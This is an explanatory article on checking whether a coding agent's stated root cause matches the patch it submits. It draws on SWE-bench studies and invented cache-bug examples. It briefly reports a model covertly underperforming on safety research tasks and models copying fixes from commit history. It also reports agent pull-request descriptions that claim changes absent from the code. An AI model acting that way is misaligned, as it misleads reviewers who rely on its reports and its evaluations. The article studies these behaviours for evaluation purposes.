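# Measuring consistency between an AI agent's stated root cause and the code it changes

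## What a diagnosis, a patch and a mismatch are

A coding agent is a language model that reads, runs and edits the code of a software project over many steps, usually to fix a bug or add a feature. An agent that repairs a bug normally leaves a stated diagnosis and a patch, which a person can check against each other. The diagnosis is what the agent wrote about the cause of the failure, which may be a place in the code, a mechanism, or both. The patch is the set of code changes it submits. The two do not have to agree. An agent can name the right function and then edit a different one, or edit the right function without changing its behaviour, and the failure in the bug report may still go away.

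A patch is consistent with the stated diagnosis if it changes the mechanism the diagnosis names, whether or not the diagnosis is true. A mismatch is most harmful when it hides a symptom fix, which is a patch that removes the reported failure but leaves its cause in place. A reviewer who trusts the explanation will think the cause is gone and have little reason to look further.

### How an agent works through a bug report

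A language model relies on a program, called the framework or scaffold, to open files and take other actions. The framework gives the model the bug report and a set of tools. The model writes an action, such as a search, a test run or an edit, and the framework carries it out and returns the output. The model sees this output before it writes its next action. The patch is the difference between the repository (the project's stored code) at the start of the run and at the time the model submits. A patch consists of one or more hunks, which are contiguous blocks of changed lines. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results it saw.

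*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, including two that handled the same bug very differently. A formatting function in Django, a Python web framework, lost precision on decimal numbers, and changing one line was enough to fix it. An agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet used 37 actions to browse the code, reproduce the bug, make a single edit, run several rounds of checks and submit. An agent built on the older GPT-4, in the same agent framework, used 36 actions. It also found the correct file, but it edited the code many times, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's own tests.

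An agent that works in order gives its diagnosis after reproducing the bug and searching for the lines responsible (fault localization), but before editing the code. The diagnosis can also come much earlier. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) describes a task from the music server Navidrome in which cache keys had to include a new parameter. In step 1 of 63, before running any command, the model Qwen3.6 wrote that it would add the parameter to the key to prevent collisions. This was correct, but the task description had already said it, so a correct diagnosis does not always mean that the agent found the cause itself.

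### Where the agent states its diagnosis

The fullest source for an agent's diagnosis is its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Wang and colleagues ran four models on 100 tasks each, and an average run had 70 steps and nearly 25,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of that text was about planning edits, navigating the repository or tracking progress. A language model extracted 191 checkable statements about the task per run. Only 2.3% of these, about four per run, concerned where the existing code falls short of what the task requires, which is the category a diagnosis belongs to. At least 9.6% of all the checkable statements were false, so a reader cannot take them on trust.

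Companies that sell models mostly hide this text. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, and the newest models return no reasoning text unless developers ask for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same rule, with the raw reasoning hidden and a summary available only on request. This is why Wang and colleagues used open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run them and read everything they write. A summary is a doubtful substitute for the raw text when checking for a mismatch, because a disagreement with the patch may be the summarising model's error.

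Frameworks also log brief thoughts beside the agent's actions. Several recent Claude models write similar progress updates before a tool call, describing what they just found and what they will do next. In Anthropic's example, a login test fails after an hour, and the model writes that the retry path never refreshes an expired token and that it will edit auth.py to add the refresh. The update contains both the diagnosis and the intended edit, so a reader can compare them with the code in auth.py. But the model may skip any of these updates, and it writes fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, so an agent may have reached a diagnosis even if its log doesn't contain one.

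Finally, the agent writes a closing summary for the user or a description for a pull request, which programmers use to propose and explain a change to a project. Mehtiyev and Assunção cite a count of over 33,000 pull requests by agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. A reviewer who receives the pull request without the trajectory has only this description to compare with the patch. Because the agent can see the finished patch when it writes the description, the description may match the patch and still differ from the diagnosis that preceded the edit.

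Anyone measuring consistency has to choose which of the agent's statements to compare with the patch, because agents drop ideas when a later check contradicts them. It would be unfair to judge a patch against a cause that the agent named in step 10 and gave up in step 20. The last diagnosis before the final edit is probably the most defensible choice, though someone reviewing a pull request will care more about the pull request's description.

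Whichever text is taken as the diagnosis, it may not report what the model computed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about the chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers found that in most of the sessions where GPT-6 Astra underperformed, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do so, according to a report that the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. A reader can still check consistency, because it is a relation between a text and some code and doesn't depend on what went on inside the model. But agreement between diagnosis and patch doesn't show that the diagnosis produced the patch, since the model may have arrived at the edit by some other route and written a fitting explanation next to it. If they disagree, the model may have had reasons for the edit that it never wrote down.

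### SWE-bench

Studies of this kind usually take their bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench and its descendants. *SWE-bench* (2023) drew 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python repositories. Each problem starts with a GitHub issue, a report of something wrong or missing, that the project's developers later addressed. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository from before the fix, but it does not see the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The others already pass and should still pass afterward, to check that the patch has broken nothing else. A task counts as resolved if the patch passes all the required tests, regardless of what the agent wrote about the cause. The developers' own fix, known as the reference patch or gold patch, serves as the answer key.

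Three variants recur in the literature. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 of the original tasks and is meant to be cheap to run. SWE-bench Verified contains 500, which OpenAI published in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,865 longer problems from 41 repositories, some of which are the private code of startups. The public part contains 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Human experts turned the raw material of each task into a problem statement and a list of requirements, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Some tasks require a new feature, and for these the nearest thing to a diagnosis is a statement of what the existing code lacks.

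Verified has since lost its value as a measure of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that require implementation details the issue never mentions, so that correct patches fail. OpenAI also tested whether models from three companies had memorized the benchmark. All of them could reproduce the reference patch or specifics of the task description for some tasks.

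OpenAI recommended Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, including some whose tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. By then, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, the log of its past changes.

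Memory and copying are arguably a bigger problem than bad tests for the study of diagnoses. On one Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought showed that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1. A model that recalls the fix, or finds it in the repository's history, doesn't need a diagnosis, and the cause it states may not have influenced the patch. Agreement between the two on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent would have worked from its diagnosis on a bug it hadn't seen before.

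### An invented bug

The bug that follows is invented, as are both patches for it.

Suppose a website caches finished pages so that it doesn't have to rebuild them for every visitor. It stores each page under a key, which a function called make_key builds from the page's address but not the visitor's language. An English visitor opens the home page, and the site caches the English version. A French visitor then requests the same address, which has the same key, so the site sends the English page. Someone reports that the French home page is in English and attaches a test that opens the home page first in English, then in French, and checks the language of what comes back.

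The agent reads the code and correctly writes that make_key leaves out the user's language, so French users get pages stored for English ones.

Patch 1 makes the home page skip the cache and changes nothing else. The site now builds the home page from scratch for every visitor, in the visitor's language.

Patch 2 has four hunks. Hunk A is in make_key, and it looks like the repair that the diagnosis calls for:

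```diff
 def make_key(request):
-    return request.path
+    return request.path + request.language
```

Hunk A leaves the key unchanged because the site calls make_key only once per request, as soon as the request arrives, and works out the visitor's language afterwards. When hunk A reads the language, it is still an empty string for every visitor. Hunk B sets a no-cache flag in the home view, the function that prepares the home page. Hunk C changes the wording of a line in log_request, which writes the site's log. Hunk D makes the render function, which delivers every page, check for the flag and bypass the cache when it finds one. Hunks B and D together do what Patch 1 does, but neither has any effect without the other.

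Both patches pass the reported test but leave every other page of the site broken, because French and English visitors still share one key for each address. They are symptom fixes, even though each comes with a true and well-written explanation of the underlying cause.

### Truth, consistency and correctness

A repair of this kind raises three yes/no questions. Is the diagnosis true? Does the patch act on it? Does the patch work, meaning it removes the fault everywhere it occurred and breaks nothing else? The answers vary more or less independently, as some more invented examples based on the same bug show.

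| Diagnosis true? | Patch acts on it? | Patch works? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent names make_key and adds the language to the key, after moving the language check ahead of it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent does the same, but its new code crashes for visitors with no language setting. |
| Yes | No | No | Patch 1 and Patch 2. |
| No | Yes | No | The agent writes that pages stay in the cache too long, and shortens their lifetime. French visitors still get English pages. |
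| No | No | Yes | The agent writes that pages stay in the cache too long, and then repairs the key correctly. |

Consistent and inconsistent patches can both work or fail, so a test of whether a patch works cannot show whether the agent did what it said. The test in the invented report does not even show whether the patch works, because it never opens a second page.

Two of the failing rows have close parallels in real trajectories. Wang and colleagues describe a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, in which the agent had to make the program reject invalid settings for Redis, a data store. DeepSeek-V3.2 added a validation method to the Redis settings, stating that the code that loads the configuration would call it. That code validates only the top-level sections, so the method never ran. The patch followed the model's reasoning, but failed because the reasoning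 was false. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the same model correctly listed a function among those it had to move into a new module. It deleted the function from the old module and imported it from the new one, but never added it to the new one, so the edit only partly carried out a sound plan. Strictly speaking, neither statement is the diagnosis of a bug (one is a belief about existing code, the other a plan), but each can be compared with the edit in the same way.

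Patch 2 is harder to classify than the table suggests. Hunk A edits the function the agent named, so someone who compared only locations would call the patch consistent. It counts as inconsistent here because the key still doesn't include the language, which leaves the mechanism unchanged. A patch can also address the mechanism without editing the named function. Suppose the agent names make_key but leaves it alone and gives each language its own cache. French visitors then get French pages everywhere. This patch is consistent if the diagnosis was that pages in different languages collide in the cache, but not if it was that make_key is wrong. Two careful readers might reach different verdicts because they disagree about how much of the agent's statement is the diagnosis.

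## Comparing the location the agent names with the code it edits

The easiest way to look for a mismatch is to list the locations the agent blames for the failure and the locations its patch edits, then check how much the two lists overlap. This requires no reference patch or tests, so it works on any bug for which the agent left a readable diagnosis.

### Measuring the overlap

Let S be the set of locations that the agent names as faulty, and D the set of locations that its patch edits. Both sets must use the same unit, which can be files, functions or lines. Three numbers then describe the overlap:

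- the share of S that the patch edits, |S ∩ D| / |S|
- the share of D that the agent named, |S ∩ D| / |D|
- the Jaccard overlap, |S ∩ D| / |S ∪ D|, which is the number of locations in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them

If the first number is low, the agent left much of the code it blamed unchanged. If the second is low, the patch changes code that the diagnosis doesn't account for. The Jaccard overlap falls in either case, so it is useful for sorting many patches but can't show which problem a particular patch has.

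In the invented cache bug, the agent blames only make_key, so S contains just that function. Patch 1 edits the home view. Patch 2 edits make_key, the home view, log_request and render.

| | Share of S edited | Share of D named | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The check catches Patch 1. Patch 2 gets a full score on the first measure, although its edit to make_key does nothing. Its two scores of 1/4 might make a reviewer suspicious, but a real fix to make_key that also required updating three callers would get the same scores.

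A location check can catch patches that pass a check of the program's output. *DataTrace* (2026) tested this on broken data pipelines with patches that filled in missing values or removed duplicate rows without any diagnosis. These patches restored the expected output in 51% of the 53 tasks whose faults the output check could detect, but they were at the true location of the fault in only 6%.

The choice of unit changes the scores a great deal. If make_key and the home view were in the same file, Patch 1 would score 1 on all three measures at file level. *AgenticRepair* (2026) compared 298 security patches with the reference patches and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.58 for files and 0.12 for modified lines.

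### Extracting the two sets

D can be extracted almost mechanically from the diff. For line-level comparison, *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) turns each hunk into a range from the first deleted line to the last, or into a single position if the hunk only inserts code. Function-level comparison is harder because some edits, such as a changed import, are outside any function. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that several function-level evaluations drop 26 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite because the fixes don't target an existing function or class. D should exclude test files. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 5,482 of 6,728 successful patches edited tests, and counting those edits would needlessly lower the share of D that the agent named.

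S is much harder to extract, because agents mostly write their diagnoses in prose. An agent may also consider several hypotheses in one run. Suppose the agent in the cache example first suspected the home view and later settled on make_key. If S includes both, Patch 1 scores 1/2, 1 and 1/2 instead of 0 on all three measures, only because of a hypothesis the agent had abandoned. Using only the last diagnosis before the final edit avoids this.

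A good explanation also names functions that it doesn't identify as the cause, because it has to trace the path from the cause to the failure. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had agents diagnose 120 real bugs in distributed systems (programs that run across many machines). The agents returned a structured list of faulty code blocks and a prose explanation. GPT-6 Astra's lists covered 59.8% of the functions that human annotators had marked as faulty, while its explanations mentioned 83.3% of them. The same answer would therefore yield a different S depending on whether S was calculated from the list or the explanation.

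The length of the list also varies. GPT-5.2-Codex named 2.3 blocks per diagnosis in one agent framework and 1.6 in another. An agent that names more blocks will tend to edit a smaller share of S, even if its patches are no worse.

Some diagnoses are too vague to match to specific functions. If the agent blames "the caching code", S could contain every function in a file or none. Scoring these cases as 0 would count vagueness as inconsistency, so it seems better to report the number of them separately. Short function names cause a similar but smaller problem, since a large project may have dozens of functions called get.

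### Sound fixes that score 0 and idle edits that score 1

A correct fix can score 0 if the agent makes it upstream of the code it named. For example, an agent might name make_key as the root cause but fix the bug by giving French pages addresses that begin with /fr/. Every page then gets a separate key for each language, which removes the collision, but all three measures are 0.

*Dynamic analysis enhances issue resolution* (2026) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. The program crashed in blockmatrix.py because code in matadd.py had produced a plain zero instead of a zero matrix. The agent SWE-agent located the fault at the crash and converted the zeros there. DAIRA, an agent that also gets a trace of the program's execution, repaired matadd.py. SWE-agent's patch has perfect file-level overlap with the location it blamed, but it leaves the cause in the code. An agent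 that blamed blockmatrix.py and then made DAIRA's edit would score 0, even though its patch would be better.

The distance between the location an agent names and the code it edits doesn't show that a fix is sound, either. *MemRepair* (2026) reports many successful security fixes in files that the human fix did not change. Often the human developers had repaired a low-level function, while the agent blocked the bad input in the code that calls it. The agent's fix stops the attack in the tested scenario, but other callers could presumably still pass bad input to the function. Comparing locations can't show whether the agent's repair is equally good or only treats a symptom, because that depends on what the other callers do.

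The opposite error is an edit in the named place that leaves the mechanism unchanged, like hunk A in Patch 2. Such an edit still counts in full toward the overlap. Real patches do contain idle code like this. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* flagged 3,753 pieces of unneeded code, 57% of them in functions that the developers had also changed. In those functions, the agents had added behaviour nobody requested or checks that have no effect. Proving that a particular hunk is idle requires a different method, which is to remove it and rerun the tests.

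A share of 0 for S is thus a good reason to read the patch closely, but a share of 1 is much weaker evidence that the fix matches the stated cause, because it shows only that the agent changed something in the place it blamed.

### How closely edits follow a supplied location

*From Finding to Fixing* (Xinyu Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) is the largest study of whether agents edit where they have been told the fault lies. They added a list of suspicious locations to the agent's task and recorded where it looked and what it edited. The lists came from six fault localization methods that use language models. Three methods work from the text of an issue and ran on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The other three work from a failing test and ran on 854 Java bugs from the Defects4J benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each tried to fix every bug once without a list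 and once with each of the three lists for that benchmark, which produced 16,248 trajectories.

The lists mostly saved time. Even without one, agents opened a file that the reference patch changes in 88.6% to 99.4% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, and the lists barely altered this. They did get agents to such a file sooner in all 18 comparisons, by 0.11 to 2.04 steps on average. They did not produce more repairs: pass@1, the share of bugs repaired with one attempt each, fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons, though no change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. (Correct locations and causes, which the same study also supplied, helped more.)

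Xinyu Shi and colleagues also measured what they call adoption, meaning that the agent's first inspection, or its first edit, involves at least one file on the list. They computed the same figure for runs in which the agent never saw the list, to find out how often it would have gone there anyway. These are three of the nine comparisons on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model and source of the list | First inspection in a listed file, without → with the list | First edit in a listed file, without → with the list |
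|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, LocAgent | 95.2% → 100.0% | 95.8% → 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4 Flash, CoSIL | 87.6% → 96.4% | 55.7% → 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OrcaLoca | 70.6% → 89.8% | 70.4% → 75.5% |

In eight of the nine comparisons on this benchmark, the lists changed what the agent inspected first more than what it edited first. The effect on first edits ranged from −5.6 to +5.1 percentage points. The lists had a stronger effect on the Java bugs, where first edits in listed files rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.5 to 11.4 points.

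The first row of the table shows why comparing S and D requires a baseline. The overlap was 96% when the agent had a list of files, but it made its first edit in one of those files almost as often without the list, so the 96% doesn't show that it was following its instructions. For the agent's own diagnosis, the baseline could be how often other runs on the same bug edit the locations in S. If nearly all of them do, high overlap is weak evidence that this agent worked from its diagnosis.

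Some lists contained none of the files that the reference patch changes. Agents usually still started with a listed file, in 34.5% to 100% of these cases depending on the setting. Of the runs that did, 34.8% to 95.9% later reached a file that the patch changes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worst, reaching one less than half the time with every method on the Java bugs.

The researchers also read 160 trajectories, 40 each from agents given no list, a list of only correct locations, a mixed list, and a list of only wrong locations. Of the 40 agents without a list, 13 revised their first judgment of where the fault was. An S built from the first location an agent names would be out of date in about a third of such runs. Even when given only correct locations, seven of 40 agents changed their explanation of the fault after reading the code.

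Of the 40 agents that received only wrong locations, 23 made their main edit in the recommended code, and nine of their patches passed the tests. The other 17 made their main edit elsewhere, and 13 of their patches passed. The second group's higher pass rate may reflect easier bugs rather than a benefit from leaving the wrong location, because the agents chose where to edit. A location counts as wrong here if it is absent from the reference patch, so some of the nine passing patches in the recommended code may be valid repairs in a different place, and others may be symptom fixes that the tests failed to catch.

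Someone else supplied all the locations in this study. An agent may well be more likely to edit a location it found itself, so the study shows that edits can fall outside a suggested location but doesn't measure how often they fall outside the one the agent identified.

### Comparing agents' own lists with their own patches

Few if any published studies seem to ask agents to list the faulty locations and then score each list against the same agent's patch. Some studies define localization by the patch itself, so they cannot detect when an agent names one place and edits another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) counts a bug as localized if the agent's patch modifies every file that the developers modified, and *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) also infers localization from the agent's patch.

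Other researchers get an explicit list of locations but give it to a separate repair run. In *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026), one agent lists files without editing anything, and a second agent receives the list as a hint. Tamoyan and colleagues produce a fuller diagnosis, with a root cause and a suggested solution for each range of lines, and pass it to existing repair agents. Both teams focus mainly on how many more bugs get fixed. Jiang and colleagues checked where the edits landed in a pilot with six bugs. When the repair agent received a diagnosis that covered the faulty blocks, it edited one of those blocks in only 9 of 18 attempts. The connection in this pilot was loose, but six bugs are too few for a reliable rate.

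*Externalizing Requirement-to-Repair Artifacts as Observable Traces for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) comes closest to recording both the location the agent names (S) and the code it edits (D). Its repair pipeline logs a target for the rationale and a target for the patch. The published results compare cases in which a target is present with cases in which it is missing, which doesn't measure whether the two targets agree. The pipeline resolved 27.6% of tasks with a rationale target and 12.5% without one, but this difference may only mean that logs for harder bugs are more often incomplete. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for a patch and for checkable claims about the bug, such as which tests expose it, but not about where the fault was. More accurate claims generally went with successful repairs, though some patches passed even when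 the accompanying claims were false.

Pull requests provide far more data but a much rougher comparison. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests by agents in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Their score checks whether the kinds of file mentioned in the description are among those changed, whether the description's length suits the size of the change, and whether its wording fits the type of task. It flagged 1.7% of the pull requests as highly inconsistent. Against human labels on 600 pull requests, 74% of its flags were right, but it found only 55% of the clearly misaligned cases. When annotators sorted 432 descriptions that were at least partly misaligned, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that was not in the code. Patch 2 would probably pass this check, since the description "add the language to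 the cache key" would match the text of hunk A.

General text similarity is even weaker. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that the average similarity between agents' descriptions and their diffs was 0.94 on one measure of meaning and 0.12 on one measure of shared words. Neither measure tests whether the patch changes what the description gives as the cause.

The missing experiment would take little work to run. The agent would list the faulty locations just before its first edit, update the list if its diagnosis changed, and submit it with the patch. The list has to come from the same run as the patch because diagnoses vary between attempts. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the share of the faulty code that a diagnosis covered changed noticeably between attempts on 12% of bugs for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Asking for the list might alter the patch, since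 an agent that has just named make_key may be more likely to edit it. Comparing the patches with those from runs without the request would show how large that effect is.

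## Comparing the agent's edits with the reference patch

Agents rarely list the code locations they think caused a bug, but every task in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks includes the developers' fix. Researchers can therefore compare an agent's edits with this reference patch across thousands of runs without interpreting the agent's explanation. The comparison shows whether the agent edited the same places as the developers. It leaves out the agent's stated diagnosis, so it can narrow the search for mismatches between diagnosis and edits but can't identify one.

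### Precision and recall at three stages

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, describe a procedure called TRAJEVAL that scores a trajectory against the reference patch. Let F be the set of files that the reference patch changes and H the set of functions that it changes. On SWE-bench Verified, F has 1.4 members on average and H has 2.1. A parser then goes through the trajectory and collects V, the files the agent viewed, R, the functions it saw in the output of its commands, and E, the functions it edited. This gives a precision and a recall for each stage:

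- Search: precision |F ∩ V| / |V|, recall |F ∩ V| / |F|
- Read: precision |H ∩ R| / |R|, recall |H ∩ R| / |H|
- Edit: precision |H ∩ E| / |E|, recall |H ∩ E| / |H|

Recall is the share of the locations the developers changed that the agent also reached, and precision is the share of the locations the agent reached that the developers also changed. If the developers changed one file and the agent opens a hundred files including that one, its search recall is perfect but its search precision is 0.01.

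Kim and colleagues sort each failed run by the earliest stage at which its recall is below 0.5:

| Label | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Search recall below 0.5 | The agent opened too few of the right files. |
| Read | Search recall at least 0.5, read recall below 0.5 | It opened the files but saw too few of the right functions. |
| Edit-Target | Read recall at least 0.5, edit recall below 0.5 | It saw the functions but mostly edited elsewhere. |
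| Edit-Quality | Edit recall at least 0.5 | It edited the right functions, and the patch still failed. |

Edit-Quality amounts to "right place, wrong patch". The invented cache bug shows how a run can fall into this category. Suppose the developers add the language to the key in make_key and also change handle_request, which is in a different file and was calling make_key too early. The agent submits Patch 2 without hunk C, so it edits make_key, the home view and render. During the run it opened four files, including the one with make_key but not the one with handle_request, and saw ten functions.

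| Stage | Developers' locations | Agent's locations | In both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Read | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| Edit | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The patch fails because the hidden tests open a second page. The agent opened only one of the two files that the developers changed, but the failure counts as Edit-Quality because no recall is below the cutoff of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, it would count as a Search failure.

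The agent framework affects how well the parser can fill V, R and E. SWE-agent has separate commands for viewing and editing files, but LiveSWEAgent offers only a command line, so the parser has to recognize every way of printing or changing a file. *ContextBench* (2026) has agents report part of this information themselves. Before submitting, they must list every source file and range of lines they examined, except test files. Such a list is easier to process, but an agent may omit something it read.

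Kim and colleagues define E as the functions changed in the submitted patch, but their algorithm collects every function the agent edits during the run, even if it later undoes the edit. A failure can therefore count as Edit-Quality when the submitted patch changes none of the right functions.

### Where failed runs go wrong

Kim and colleagues applied TRAJEVAL to 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three agent frameworks. Besides SWE-bench Verified, they used PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The table breaks down the failures of the five stronger models in SWE-agent. Each cell gives the share on SWE-bench Verified, then the share on PolyBench Verified.

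| Model | Search | Read | Edit-Target | Edit-Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7% → 18.8% | 4.3% → 41.3% | 20.9% → 8.7% | 68.1% → 31.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.6% → 27.8% | 8.0% → 30.1% | 14.2% → 8.8% | 69.1% → 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 9.1% → 28.0% | 10.7% → 39.8% | 13.4% → 11.1% | 66.8% → 21.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 11.7% → 26.8% | 10.8% → 36.6% | 10.8% → 11.5% | 66.7% → 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.7% → 38.3% | 7.2% → 25.8% | 10.4% → 11.2% | 64.7% → 24.7% |

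On SWE-bench Verified, about two thirds of these models' failures came after they had reached and edited the right functions. The share was similar in OpenHands, another open-source framework, at 60.8% to 67.7%. In LiveSWEAgent it was 57.6% to 67.6% for three of the models but only 39.5% and 33.2% for the two Qwen3-Coder models, which had many more Search and Read failures there. Kim and colleagues suspect that the bare command line made the work harder, but a parser that missed some of the models' shell commands would produce the same pattern.

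Search and Read failures together made up 11.0% to 24.9% of the total on SWE-bench Verified, but 57.9% to 67.8% on PolyBench. Kim and colleagues conclude that multilingual repositories make it harder to find the right code. GPT-5's Read failures rose the most, from 4.3% to 41.3%. It seems odd that such a capable model would so often open the right file but miss the right function, so some of the increase may come from the difficulty of identifying functions in four languages.

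Edit-Quality remained the most common failure for all five models in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified when Kim and colleagues changed the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7, with shares between 53% and 72%. Recall can take only a few values when the reference patch changes one or two functions. With two functions it is 0, 1/2 or 1, so a cutoff of 0.7 requires the agent to reach both. The stricter cutoff lowered the five models' Edit-Quality shares by 10 to 13 points, and most of the difference went to Search, as in the cache example.

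Precision was low at every stage. On SWE-bench Verified, edit precision averaged 0.25 in SWE-agent, 0.18 in OpenHands and 0.15 in LiveSWEAgent, so most of the functions the agents edited were not ones the developers had changed. Search precision was between 0.08 and 0.12. An agent has to read code to rule it out, so low search precision is not a serious fault. Low edit precision is more relevant to a study of diagnoses, because a reviewer would want to know how each extra edit relates to the stated cause.

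### What "right place, wrong patch" can contain

In the worked case, the agent diagnosed the bug correctly but didn't act on that diagnosis in its patch. Suppose another agent wrote that pages stay in the cache too long, and shortened their lifetime by editing the same three functions. Its patch would be consistent with its diagnosis but fail because the diagnosis is false. A third agent might understand the bug but make a coding error in those functions. All three runs could have the same six scores, and if they did, TRAJEVAL would put them all under Edit-Quality.

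GPT-5 in SWE-agent attempted 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and failed 34% of them. TRAJEVAL sorted 163 of these failures and labelled 111 Edit-Quality, but a mismatch between diagnosis and patch might be behind all 111 or none of them. Kim and colleagues divide Edit-Quality failures further by what the agent did to the code. In more than a quarter of them, across all seven models, the agent repeatedly edited the right file, but none of those edits survived into the final patch.

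Mismatches can also occur outside this group. Patch 1 edits only the home view, so its edit recall is 0. If the agent had read both of the developers' functions, the failure would be labeled Edit-Target. An agent that blamed the home view and then edited it would get the same label, even though its patch matches its diagnosis. Successful runs get no label, so these counts exclude symptom fixes that pass the tests.

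The reference patch would be far more useful if the comparison also included the agent's list of blamed locations. If an agent blamed the functions that the developers changed but edited others, it probably found the cause and failed to act on it. If it blamed other functions but edited the ones the developers changed, its patch may be better than its explanation. On a public benchmark, the second pattern could also mean that the model remembered the fix.

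### Files, functions and hunks in the submitted patch

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* compares only the submitted patch with the reference patch, so edits that the agent later undid don't affect the result. A patch matches at the file, function or hunk level if it covers every file, function or hunk in the reference patch, even if it also makes other edits. At the hunk level, a patch gets partial credit if it covers every hunk to within five lines. The study used public or newly collected runs of OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, and the ranges below span all three agents.

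| The patch covers | Lite, successful | Lite, failed | Verified, successful | Verified, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file | 93.5–97.3% | 72.5–81.4% | 92.2–95.8% | 59.3–67.1% |
| Every function | 21.3–33.5% | 18.0–27.2% | 27.9–31.9% | 13.8–16.1% |
| Every hunk exactly | 2.7–5.9% | 0.5–1.6% | 5.1–8.4% | 0.0–1.3% |
| Every hunk, but only to within five lines | 9.3–11.8% | 3.9–10.4% | 9.6–12.6% | 2.4–5.2% |

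Successful patches nearly always changed the files that the developers changed, but so did most failed ones. Covering the functions that the developers changed was a better sign of success on Verified, where successful patches did so about twice as often as failed ones. This difference did not always hold on Lite, where OpenHands covered every such function in 26.6% of its successful patches and 27.2% of its failed ones.

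An agent can solve a task by changing different code from the reference patch. In one SymPy bug, dividing polynomials gave a wrong answer, and only SWE-agent solved the task. It concluded that the code was using integer division where it needed fractions, so it added a check that compares the simplified value with the original and keeps the original number type if the two differ. The developers had instead changed a utility function that converts fractions to polynomials. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* presents SWE-agent's patch as a success for defensive programming. The patch could be a sound alternative, or it could catch the bad value in one calculation while the utility function still produces it elsewhere. In either case, the patch acts on the cause that SWE-agent stated, so a reader can check the explanation against the code.

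*Beyond Accuracy* applies the same test at file level to 404 bugs whose reference patches have at least two hunks. The agents were the command-line coding tools of four companies:

| Agent | Patch covers every reference file | Patch passes all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 267 (66.1%) | 375 (92.8%) |
| Codex | 304 (75.2%) | 353 (87.4%) |
| Gemini CLI | 199 (49.3%) | 174 (43.1%) |
| Qwen Code | 163 (40.4%) | 109 (27.0%) |

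Claude Code repaired 375 bugs but covered all the developers' files for only 267, so at least 108 of its passing patches left out a file that the developers changed. For Codex, the minimum is 49. Unless many of the passing patches are wrong, these results contradict the researchers' claim that an agent cannot produce a correct fix without covering all the developers' files. The patches that left out a file may be valid repairs, incomplete fixes or symptom fixes, so they would be good candidates for a manual check of the agent's diagnosis against its patch.

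The data also include clear cases where an agent edited the right files but wrote an incorrect patch. All the agents failed to fix 12 of the bugs, but for seven of those, at least one agent changed every file in the reference patch. For one bug in a Java data-processing library, three agents did so and all three failed. The criterion is generous, because an agent that edited every file in the project would also meet it.

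### Whether one reference patch is a fair answer key

An agent that fixes a bug in a different place from the developers is scored as if it had failed to locate the bug. How often this happens depends largely on the unit of comparison.

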